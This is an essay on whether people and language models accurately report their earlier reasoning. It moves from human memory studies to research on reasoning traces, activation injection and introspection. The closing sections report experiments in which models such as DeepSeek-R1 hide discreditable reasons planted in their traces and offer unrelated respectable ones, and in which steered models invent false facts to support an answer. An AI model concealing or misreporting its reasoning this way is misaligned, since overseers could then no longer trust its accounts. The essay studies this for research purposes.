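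The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the experiment on homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their predictions averaged 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three predicted.

The people choosing stockings may still have been wrong about themselves. They had no reason to think about the position of a pair of stockings, while Morris's participants had to read a table of attributes to make their choices. Ericsson and Simon's account allows for accurate reports in Morris's study, since people can sometimes recall a procedure that they knowingly used on every trial. But the reports could also be inaccurate, because the participants answered general questions after 100 choices, and such questions can lead people to theorize. Nadia made her decision only once, so she had no repeated procedure to recall.

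The results for school choice are less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compares the weights implied by parents' choices between schools with how important the parents said each attribute was. The average correlation between the two was only 0.39. In about 16% of the choices, parents would have picked a different school if they had followed their stated weights.

The two sets of correlations measure different things, so the gap between them is misleading. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes mattered more to her. The correlations for parents show whether the parents who said an attribute mattered most to them, compared with other parents, also gave it the most weight in their choices. If parents used the rating scale differently, the second kind of correlation would be lower but the first would not, because each parent could still correctly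 rank how much the attributes mattered to her. The parents also made only about 14 choices each, which makes their weights harder to estimate.

A more serious question about Morris's results is whether people remembered their weights at all. Someone who wanted a large kitchen during the task probably still wants one ten minutes later, so she can report the weight correctly by asking herself what she cares about now, just as players in the box game could repeat a choice by deciding again. In the later experiments, the researchers even asked people which of two imagined options they would have preferred, to find out whether each attribute counted for or against a home or film.

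The comparison with observers doesn't rule this out, because the observers had no access to the other person's present preferences. Morris and colleagues consider whether people relied on personal theories about themselves, and give some evidence that they didn't. For example, people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. But experience has little to do with whether someone knows what she wants today. The experiment therefore shows that people know a good deal about what guides their choices, but not how much of that knowledge comes from memory.

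### Which experiments changed a goal

Several of these experiments changed something that could *affect* people's goals, but none gave people opposite goals while leaving their beliefs about themselves alone.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Was it a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson | A possible influence on the judgement | No |
| Russo and colleagues | When people reported, and what they could see | No |
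| Goethals and Reckman | Present opinion | No, though people may have wanted to seem consistent |
| Conway and Ross | Whether people took the course | Partly, but it also changed their beliefs about improvement |
| Henkel and Mather | Which option people believed they had chosen | Partly, but it also changed what they could sensibly guess |
| Johansson and colleagues | Which photograph people received | No |
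| Morris and colleagues | The options, and who reported the weights | No |

The closest experiment that tried to change a goal tested memory for behaviour. In 1990, Rasyid Sanitioso, Ziva Kunda and Geoffrey Fong used the method from Kunda's example, in which students learn that either extraversion or introversion brings success, and asked the students to recall events from their own lives. Those who had learned that introversion brings success were more likely to begin with a memory of being introverted, and students were faster to recall memories that fitted the favoured trait.

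This is good evidence that a wish can guide a search through memory, but it isn't conclusive. A student who thinks of herself as successful, and has just learned that introverts succeed, also has a reason to *expect* that she has been introverted. The researchers also had no record of what had happened, so they could show that the selection of memories changed but not whether either selection was accurate.

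Morris's method could supply the missing record. Researchers could have people choose homes for a family with young children, then tell half of them that they will next choose for a retired couple and the other half that they will choose for a student. Before starting the second task, everyone would report the weights they had used for the family. Comparing these reports with the weights estimated from their choices would show whether each group's errors were biased towards the priorities of its new task, and by how much. Since neither new task gives people a flattering set of weights to remember, an effect would be evidence of goal-relevant memory. To test for motivated memory, the researchers would also have to give people a reason to be proud of one set of weights.

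## Recollections checked against records from life

Experimenters can record whatever they plan to ask about, but they can rarely give people a strong reason to care about it, or wait years before asking. Some researchers have instead used existing records, such as school reports, sales rankings and, in one case, secret tape recordings. The people they studied often had much more at stake than a small payment, but the researchers had no control over what those people wanted.

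### John Dean and the White House tapes

In June 1972, police arrested five men in the Democratic National Committee's offices in Washington's Watergate building. The men had planned to tap the telephones as part of an illegal effort to help President Richard Nixon win re-election. White House officials tried to hide their involvement, and Nixon's counsel, John Dean, played a central part in the cover-up.

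A year later, Dean gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, so he used newspaper cuttings to recall what he had been doing at each point. He did not know that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in the Oval Office.

In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the published transcripts. He concentrated on the only two meetings in the testimony for which he had apparently unedited transcripts.

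The first conversation took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury charged the five burglars and two minor figures but nobody more senior. Dean told the senators that Nixon began by praising his work and saying he was pleased the case had stopped where it did. Dean said he replied modestly and warned Nixon that the cover-up might one day unravel.

According to the transcript, Nixon said none of this at the start of the meeting. He did compliment Dean later, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not recall that phrase. Dean gave no such warning, and instead assured Nixon that nothing would "come crashing down" by election day, 54 days away.

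Neisser thinks Dean remembered the meeting as he wished it had gone. Dean's errors made him seem more important to Nixon, and wiser about the risks, than he had been. Hindsight bias could also explain the imaginary warning, since the cover-up had collapsed by the time he testified.

The warning is also the part of Dean's testimony most like a report of past reasoning, because it concerns how he judged the danger. The transcript shows that he didn't express any doubt to Nixon, but it doesn't show whether he felt any. He could have expected the cover-up to last until the election but privately doubted that it would last much longer.

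Dean's memory was better for the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, which he had requested to tell Nixon how serious things had become. He had prepared his remarks, including the phrase that there was a cancer close to the presidency, and did most of the talking for the first hour. His testimony about that hour was largely accurate, although he wrongly claimed to have said that the cancer would kill the President. Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, then joined them for another 45 minutes, which Dean barely mentioned to the senators.

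Throughout that meeting, Nixon kept saying that he could get a million dollars to pay the burglars for their silence. Dean remembered this vividly, down to Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning towards Haldeman, but he placed it at a meeting on 13 March, whose transcript contains no such remark.

Neisser blames Dean's ego for the wrong date. He suggests that Dean thought of 21 March as the day of his own great speech, and so could not imagine that anything else worth mentioning had happened that day. This is less convincing than the rest of Neisser's interpretation, because people can easily confuse similar meetings without any motive. Dean may also have wanted to incriminate Nixon, since the earlier date meant that Nixon had agreed to pay before Dean explained the situation to him.

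Dean may also have said some things for effect, though Neisser doubts that he was lying about the September meeting, because the real conversation was just as incriminating as the one he described. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first admitted that he could not recall some of them. As Baker persisted, Dean claimed that his wording of one compliment was close to exact, and insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that does not appear in the transcript. Neisser accepts that Dean may have feared losing credibility if he could quote nothing, and that he may have deliberately misrepresented his earlier optimism.

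Even so, Neisser argues that Dean was right about the larger course of events. Nixon knew about the cover-up, wanted it to succeed and was willing to pay for it, and the most senior members of his staff went to prison for doing what Dean said they had done. Neisser thinks Dean took what many conversations had in common and attached it to particular occasions. Neisser calls such memories "repisodic", because what seems to be a single episode stands for a repeated one. On this account, Dean remembered the million dollars because Nixon mentioned it so often, and the cancer remark because he had rehearsed it himself.

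This is plausible but would be hard to disprove. Neisser had no rule for deciding when a false detail is still true to the general theme, and he already knew how the trials had ended. He also makes an exception for anything that affected Dean's sense of his own importance. That is a large exception for the study of introspective reports, because people who explain how they reached a conclusion are always describing their own part in events. Neisser says that a single case can't show whether everyone's memory works this way, and guesses that Dean reconstructed more than most people would.

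### School grades and the ceiling problem

In *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996) compared 3,220 high school grades recalled by 99 college students with the students' actual grades. The students correctly recalled 89% of their As but only 29% of their Ds. When they were wrong, they usually remembered a higher grade than they had received. Patihis and colleagues point out that the students knew the researchers would have access to their real grades, so they had little reason to lie.

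In *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008) asked people to recall their college grades one to 54 years later. When they gave a wrong grade, it was too high 81% of the time.

The limits of the grading scale could produce some of the apparent flattery in these results. A student can only misremember an A as a lower grade, but can misremember a D as any of three higher grades or as a fail. People with poor but unbiased memories would therefore tend to remember their worst grades as better than they were and their best grades as worse. A researcher who looked only at weak students would see only the first error and might conclude that the students were flattering themselves.

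How people guess matters too. Suppose a student earned 14 As, four Bs and two Cs, forgets half of each, and guesses the forgotten grades. The table compares two ways of guessing, neither of which involves a wish to look good.

| How she guesses | As correct | Bs correct | Cs correct | Average errors, too high and too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses A, her usual grade | 100% | 50% | 50% | 3.0 and 0 |
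| Guesses each grade as often as she earned it | 85% | 60% | 55% | 2.3 and 2.3 |

A student who usually got As would remember her As best whether she was inflating her grades or just guessing her usual grade when she forgot, so the drop in accuracy from 89% to 29% is weak evidence of a motive. Her errors could also all be too high just because she guessed A, the highest grade. A student who usually got Cs and guessed C whenever she forgot would remember her As and Bs as lower than they were, so the most useful evidence would come from students with mostly poor grades.

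Bahrick, Hall and Berger accept that good students can infer many of their grades correctly because the grades are so alike, and they also think people rehearse good grades more often. But they attribute the errors that raise grades to people filling gaps in memory with whatever pleases them.

The researchers had expected students with less accurate memories to make more one-sided errors, but found no relation between the two. They concluded that students forget a grade for reasons other than wishing it had been better, and then guess in their own favor. If they are right, the bias arises when students reconstruct the grade, rather than from anything like Freud's repression.

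A finer scale reduces the ceiling problem, since few people get the top score. *Overestimation Bias in Self-reported SAT Scores* (Mayer, Stull and colleagues, 2007) compared the scores 650 college students reported for the SAT, an American admissions test, with their real scores. About half were accurate, 39% reported too high a score and 10% too low. On average, the students overstated their scores by 25 points.

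*Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* describes two studies in which investors remembered the returns on their most important recent trades as higher than they were. In the second study, investors also selectively forgot some trades. But the investors looked up and reported the real returns themselves, so the check on their memories was not fully independent.

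Another solution is to look only at grades in the middle of the scale. Roy-Chowdhury (2024), in *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss*, used interviews, mostly from the late 1980s, in which Baltimore schoolchildren recalled their latest mathematics grade as Excellent, Good, Satisfactory or Unsatisfactory. Of the children who had received one of the two middle grades, 76% recalled it correctly in spring, a month or two after their report card. In autumn, several months after the report card, only 48% did, and nearly all the additional errors were overestimates.

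Random guessing can't explain this. A pupil who got Satisfactory has two better grades to choose from and one worse, so random errors would be too high at most twice as often as too low. But pupils may have guessed the grade they would normally expect, and their expectations were optimistic, since only 9% of those who went on to get Unsatisfactory had predicted it.

Roy-Chowdhury argues that dishonesty could not make the bias grow between spring and autumn. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because nobody paid the pupils to be accurate, and they may have felt freer to exaggerate a grade from the previous school year than one from the previous month.

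### Managers who remembered a better rank

The managers studied in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) had stronger reasons to know their results. Each ran a shop in a food and drink chain and competed with the others for a quarterly bonus. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary. After each quarter, the managers received a table ranking all of them and discussed it with a senior manager.

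In late 2015, the researchers asked managers to recall their rank for the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. The managers could not use their phones or talk to each other. They earned $1.50 if their answer was within ten places of their actual rank, and the researchers promised not to show their answers to the firm.

By that standard, 56% of managers remembered their rank as better than it was, and 24% remembered it as worse. On average, the remembered rank was more than 30 places too good. Still, managers with better actual ranks generally remembered better ones (the correlation was 0.71).

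Huffman and colleagues addressed the ceiling problem. The best managers made only small errors in recalling their ranks, while those in the middle mostly remembered doing better than they had. If managers had forgotten their ranks without bias, the best should have erred downwards about as much as the worst erred upwards, and those in the middle should have erred equally in both directions. The bias also remained when the researchers left out the bottom fifth of managers.

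The best managers may have remembered their results accurately for a simpler reason than wanting to remember success. The firm held parties for highly ranked managers, which must have made those results more memorable. But the parties can't explain why managers in the middle remembered their results as better than they were.

The researchers also asked managers to recall some of the separate scores that determined their rank. Managers' memory was most accurate, and their errors were least lopsided, for a score that depended partly on other shops in the area. This supports the role of self-image, since people who mainly want to think well of themselves would have less reason to distort a score they share with others, although the group score may also have been easier to remember.

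Managers could have exaggerated to impress the researchers, since doing so cost them at most $1.50. They had more to lose when the researchers offered about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the ranking the managers would reach in the fourth quarter. For the 77 managers with long enough records, the researchers compared these predictions with a statistical forecast based on past results. Of these managers, 48% were more optimistic than the forecast and 21% were less optimistic.

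Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be too optimistic, though this estimate is imprecise because there were so few managers. In a larger group, managers' predictions were also more closely related to the rank they remembered than to the rank they had achieved.

This is consistent with managers basing their predictions on distorted memories. But a manager who thinks highly of himself might use that opinion both to guess his past rank and to predict his next one. Huffman and colleagues accept that the same motive could cause both errors.

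Roy-Chowdhury partly addresses this by comparing each pupil with themselves at different times. Pupils were about eight percentage points more likely to be overconfident about their next grade after remembering the last one as higher than it was. This comparison rules out a permanently high opinion of oneself as the explanation, but not a temporary rise in confidence.

However, people with biased memories can still make accurate forecasts. Liu and Wang, in *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, studied students who had to estimate their entrance exam scores before choosing schools. The students remembered their past scores as higher than they were, especially when they had done badly. Yet they estimated their entrance exam scores accurately, even though they relied on those inflated memories. Something must have offset the bias when the estimate affected an important choice.

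### How the errors compare with those in the laboratory

The errors lean in the same direction as those in most laboratory studies of giving and test scores. Among people who misremembered, about 70% of the managers and 80% of the SAT takers remembered doing better than they had. The bias also grew with time among the Baltimore pupils, as it did in Gödker's experiment.

Comparing the size of the bias is harder because the studies measured different things. The SAT students' average error was 0.31 standard deviations, near the bottom of the 0.30 to 0.54 range that Carlson and colleagues found among people who gave less than they thought fair. But the SAT figure includes students who were happy with their scores, so the bias among disappointed students may have been larger.

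This agreement makes it unlikely that flattering errors occur only in artificial tasks or only within minutes of an event. It does not show that goals cause these errors, because the studies did not vary the students' or managers' goals. A student who wishes they had earned an A often has a reason to expect one too, so expectation could also explain the error.

Researchers could separate the two by asking students to recall their grades while considering a randomly assigned course, either an honours course or a well-funded course for people who had struggled at school. They would tell everyone that they would check the official grades before offering a place, and would pay for accurate answers. If students considering the honours course recalled grades higher than their real ones and the others recalled lower ones, their expectations about themselves would be a poor explanation, because random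 assignment should have made those expectations similar in both groups.

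## What a language model can draw on when asked about its earlier reasoning

Researchers can list what a language model might use to work out its earlier reasoning much more completely than they can list what a student might use to work out an old grade, because they control the text the model receives, can alter its internal activity, and can run the same conversation many times.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use the model. At each step, the model processes all the text in its context and scores every possible next token. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

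Each token passes through a stack of layers, which produce numbers called activations. Components called attention heads let later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones. Recomputing earlier activations for every new token would be slow, so the software keeps the ones it will need again in a cache.

Suppose Nadia had asked a chatbot in March whether to take the job. The model writes a reasoning trace that weighs the commute, her worry about managing people and the rumour, then advises her to say no. If she later asks why, its explanation can draw on four things:

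1. Text still in context. The model can read its own advice word for word, and also its trace if the software has left it there.
2. Cached activations. These may carry information that the words do not, such as a consideration that influenced the model but never appeared in its text.
3. Tendencies stored in its weights. If training has led the model to give commutes a lot of weight, it may be able to report this without any access to the conversation in March.
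4. Notes or summaries saved earlier. If Nadia starts a new conversation in November, the software may supply a note such as "advised against job, long commute".

A model has an exact copy of the text in its context, but it may still fail to use it. Models lose track of long conversations even when the whole history is available. A model can also conceal a reason that appears in its trace, as DeepSeek-R1 did in examples from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026).

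Cached activations have no close equivalent in human memory. While the weights stay fixed, the activations depend only on the text, so two conversations with identical text have the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chance enters only when the software picks a token, which then becomes part of the text. A model therefore can't have privately made different decisions in two conversations whose text is identical.

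### When the reasoning trace disappears

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, summarize how four providers treat traces when a developer's software sends them a conversation:

| Provider | What the developer can see | What happens to traces from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted trace | Stay available within the same line of models; OpenAI recommends keeping them |
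| Anthropic | Readable summary, encrypted trace | Anthropic's servers remove them |
| Google (Gemini) | Encrypted "thought signatures" | Google does not check that they are present, but warns that results may get worse without them |
| DeepSeek | Plain text | DeepSeek's servers ignore them; it advises discarding them |

These rules can change with a new version, so anyone checking a model's report needs to know which rule applied at the time. The trace usually survives while a model is working on a single request, such as when it calls several software tools in a row. The trace is most likely to be lost when a service passes a conversation from one provider's model to another's, because services usually delete all of it at that point.

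Without its trace, Nadia's chatbot can still read its advice but not the passage where it weighed her worry about managing people. The cache doesn't help if the software builds the next request from the shortened text, because the model then computes the same activations as if the trace had never existed. The chatbot has to explain its advice using the transcript Nadia can see and whatever tendencies are in its weights. If the developer logged the full trace, the person checking the report has a better record than the model giving it.

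When software deletes a model's whole reasoning trace, the answer remains, and it usually argues for the conclusion. The model may therefore have kept more of the supporting reasons than the opposing ones. Unlike Omar's selective memory, the deletion itself favours neither side, because the software removes all the reasons in the trace regardless of any goal.

To measure how much models rely on their earlier reasoning traces, Li and colleagues gave eight open models tasks that required calling software tools over two to eight turns. They compared runs that kept all the traces with runs that deleted those from earlier turns. In both, the models could still see their earlier actions and the results. Deleting the traces reduced one model's success rate by 51.3 percentage points but raised another's by 3.9. Size did not explain the difference, since the effect varied by more than 50 points among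 models of similar size, with about 32 billion parameters.

Some models compensated for the loss of their traces, while others repeated the same calls or failed without obvious signs of trouble. The researchers did not ask the models to explain themselves, so the experiment can't show how much deleting traces harms the models' reports. It does show that some models need information from their traces that they can't easily recover from their actions.

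### Rereading the conversation

A model can sometimes infer a fact about itself from text it has written. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens and that the model cannot access directly. At a low temperature, Gemini correctly concluded that its temperature was low, citing how consistent and unsurprising its recent responses had been. At a high temperature, it denied having such a setting.

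Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal kind of introspection, because the setting affected the text and the text led to the answer. But another reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text, so the answer would not meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge.

Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its process. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have read anything aloud, and they think it was most likely imitating the way people describe writing. Both examples come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

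A model can even report a choice that it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a single-author preprint, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

Every conversation had the same text until the final question, so the model was in the same state each time just before it. It could not have chosen option 3 in one conversation and option 7 in another. It might have favored several options at once, but then it had no single earlier choice to report. The choice it reported did not exist until the software picked a token for the answer.

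In another version, the text included a statement that the model's secret choice was option 8. When asked, the model then gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. The models could also explain their choices, reporting the reason in the text if there was one and otherwise giving reasons that fitted the choice. An explanation that fits a choice is therefore weak evidence that the reason came before the choice.

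A model that writes a reasoning trace could choose option 7 in it, then lose that choice when the software removes the trace. If the model later says "4", the visible conversation will look the same as if it had never chosen. Telling the two cases apart requires a log of the trace.

Shkolnikov's result is also relevant to saved notes, because the model receives them as text. The experimenter chose option 8, yet the models reported it as their own choice. Like Ike with his diary, a model can repeat a note almost perfectly and still be wrong about what happened, so the accuracy of its report depends heavily on who or what wrote the note. An AI agent can also leave things out of its own summaries, and a goal could influence what it omits.

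### Altering the cached activations

Testing the cache is harder, because a model might work out anything it reports by rereading the text. Researchers therefore change the activations but not the text. They find the pattern of activations associated with a concept such as bread by comparing the model's activations when the concept is mentioned with those when it isn't. They then inject the concept by adding this pattern to the activations for some other text.

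Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method with Anthropic's Claude models. He gave a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident.

Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the forced word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the forced reply, the model more often said it had intended the word. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, nor did injecting bread later, while the model was reading the question. The answer therefore depended on activations from before the forced word, not just on whether bread was active when the model answered.

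When the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. People in the choice blindness experiments did much the same. But most of them didn't notice that the photographs had been swapped, whereas Opus 4.1 usually said it had not meant to write the forced word, unless Lindsey had also altered its earlier activations.

The model may have consulted a stored intention to say "bread". Or it may have worked out afresh what it would have said, using activations that made the sentence seem related to bread. Lindsey treats these as two ends of a range, and the experiment does not show where the model falls on it.

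Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the cache more completely in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it computed the cached activations for an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then stopped injecting and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

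The researchers measured the probability of "yes" rather than counting answers. With no further information in the prompt, it was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document that explained how information could travel through the cache and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The effect depended heavily on the prompt. Accuracy in the table is the average of how often the model would correctly say "yes" after an injection and how often it would correctly say "no" without one. Guessing would score 50%.

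| Model | How the prompt described the change | Extra text in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Correctly, as altered activations | None | 50% |
| Qwen 32B | Correctly | Explanatory document | 70% |
| Qwen 32B | Wrongly, as altered weights | Explanatory document | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | Vaguely, as a concept made more salient | None | 68% |
| Qwen 32B | Vaguely | Meaningless filler | 84% |
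| Qwen 72B | Correctly | None | 55% |
| Qwen 72B | Correctly | Explanatory document | 89% |
| Llama 70B | Correctly | None | 75% |
| Llama 70B | Correctly | Explanatory document | 38% |

The document helped both Qwen models but made Llama worse than chance. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a false description of the change worked at least as well as a true one, and meaningless filler helped when the description was vague. So the models weren't simply learning from the document where to look. The researchers suggest explanations but have not tested them.

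They also translated the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. In Qwen 32B, the gap between injected and ordinary conversations was large at around layer 60 of 64, then shrank sharply in the last few layers. Information about the injection was still present near the end of the model's processing, but in many conditions it had little effect on the answer. This is a little like the words that Tulving and Pearlstone's participants remembered only when given category names. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore still have relevant information.

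The model didn't necessarily choose to withhold the information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged the model from making unusual claims about itself, that such claims may be unlikely continuations of the text it learned from, or that it may answer "no" by default to unfamiliar questions.

General disruption may also explain some of the effect. Injections barely changed responses to questions with obvious answers, but they shifted responses to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under some prompts, this shift was larger than the one for the question about injected thoughts.

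The researchers could often tell from the model's late layers which of nine concepts they had injected, which general disruption would not explain. With the best prompt, they identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". However, this may show only that the injected concept was still active, not that the model recognized it as injected earlier.

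### The dispute over what detection shows

The main criticism of this research concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he told Claude models that he might inject thoughts into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. They tested other models and added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed Lindsey's original test, often reported an injected thought in this condition.

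The researchers then gave the models the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and tended to report an injected thought, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything unusual. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. Such a program could be accurate without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

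Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just put it into words. In a harder test, they showed models ten labelled words and asked which word's activations had been altered, with "none" as a possible answer.

Three models from different families picked the right word 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. When the researchers put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting the concept, the models rarely pointed to that concept. An odd word in the text was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which partly answers Singh and colleagues.

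These figures show what the models can do under favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, then tested concepts that had done well in an earlier round. The models also raised false alarms. When nothing had changed, the Llama model correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time, and only 13% with one set of labels.

Zou and colleagues also found that one or two attention heads in each model helped select which word to report, while 32 others affected whether the model reported a change at all. Blocking the injection's effect on those 32 heads could suppress a report even when information about the location was still available. Retaining information and reporting it therefore depend on partly separate components, at least in this task.

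Much of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. For reports of past reasoning, it matters more whether earlier internal activity can affect a later answer when the text alone couldn't supply the information. Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments meet that condition by design, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim to have shown richer self-monitoring.

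A more serious limitation is that researchers inserted the concepts artificially, at strengths chosen to have an effect. Nadia's chatbot would need to recover something that arose during its ordinary reasoning and that it never wrote down. None of these experiments shows that a model can do that.

### Knowing a tendency without remembering a choice

A model can also describe how it tends to make decisions, even when it has no access to any of them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, including Macbeth looking for a flat. They gave each character random weights, positive or negative, for five attributes, such as a flat's size and ceiling height. The training examples showed each character's choices but never stated the weights.

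The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated how much weight the models gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For versions without the special training, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

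The models never chose and reported in the same conversation, so they could not have reread their choices or used cached activations from them. Their reports must have come from what training had stored in their parameters. This is a kind of self-knowledge, though it concerned how the model would choose while playing Macbeth. The people in Morris's experiments reported the weights behind their choices more accurately than the models did, but they may have relied partly on memory.

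A model that acts on a tendency may not be able to report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the training with open Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences accurately.

They then trained another version of that largest model and tested it at two points. The table's middle column shows how closely its choices matched the intended weights, and the last column shows how closely its reports matched its choices.

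| Point in training | Correlation for choices | Correlation for reports |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model was already following preferences that it could barely describe. Atkinson and colleagues found that the preferences moved to earlier layers as the model's reports improved. They suggest that the model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words. A test on a smaller model with 40 layers supports this idea. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

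The chatbot can use its weights to give a plausible explanation of a particular decision, but the explanation may be wrong. If it usually treats commutes as important, it can say that the commute decided the matter in March, and it will often be right. But if something unusual in Nadia's message decided it, the weights contain no record of that.

Developers also replace and retrain models, so the model that answers in November may have different weights from the one that gave the advice. If retraining has changed its goals, it may explain the old advice by its new goals, much as players in the box game "remembered" choices by deciding again.

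### What a reasoning trace leaves out

Even a complete trace may omit what settled the answer, because a model may favour one answer before it starts writing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They recorded each model's activations just before it began its written reasoning, and used a probe, a simple statistical test, to predict its final answer from those activations.

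The probe's score was how often it would rank a case that ended in "yes" above one that ended in "no". Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. On three of the four tasks, all but one of the scores were above 0.9. On the fourth, a logical deduction task, they ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning generally improved accuracy most on that task, so the models were probably working out more of the answer as they wrote.

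The probe seems to have done more than detect the right answer, which the models usually gave. On one task, the smallest Gemma model was right only 77% of the time, and the probe still scored 0.997. It could hardly have done so well unless it was also predicting the model's mistakes.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards "yes" or "no" while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and was more effective than random changes of the same size. Some models made false claims that supported the new answer. For example, one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Neither kind of trace recorded the push that had changed the answer.

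The models were small and older than those now in wide use. The researchers also tried the method on a model trained to reason at length, but pushing in either the chosen direction or a random one rarely changed its answers. Early commitment may therefore be less common, or harder to manipulate, in the models whose traces people most want to check.

Models use what their traces contain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's trace with one of similar length that the model had written for a different question, and the original answer became less likely in every model tested. Cox and colleagues found that a misleading trace often changed answers, even on a task where deleting the trace usually made no difference. So a trace can influence an answer without showing where the answer first came from.

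Suppose the chatbot became more likely to advise against the job as soon as it processed the words "eighty-minute commute", then wrote three paragraphs about the difficulty of managing people. If it later cites management as its main reason, its report will match what it wrote but may still be wrong about what drove the advice. To find out whether the commute mattered, researchers would have to rerun the conversation with a different commute length and see whether the advice changed.

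## Experiments on how models explain their earlier answers

A reasoning trace may omit what settled an answer, so researchers sometimes insert a reason into the trace themselves. If the answer changes, they know at least one cause of the change and can check whether the model mentions it.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Yijie Hao and three colleagues did this with three open models. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time.

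The researchers then wrote part of the model's trace, giving a first-person reason for leaving out the expected item, and the model continued from there. Some of the reasons sounded harmless, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others reflected badly on the model, such as that it hated humans and Einstein was human. Each model answered each request 100 times with each kind of reason. The researchers then asked a follow-up question, such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

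A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own thinking. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority judgment of three human judges on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the item | Replies that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Harmless | 7.1% | 70.9% |
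| Qwen3-235B | Discreditable | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmless | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Discreditable | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Discreditable | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Both kinds of reason usually changed the list, but all three models disclosed the harmless kind far more often. When they didn't disclose the reason, they often gave an unrelated but respectable one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

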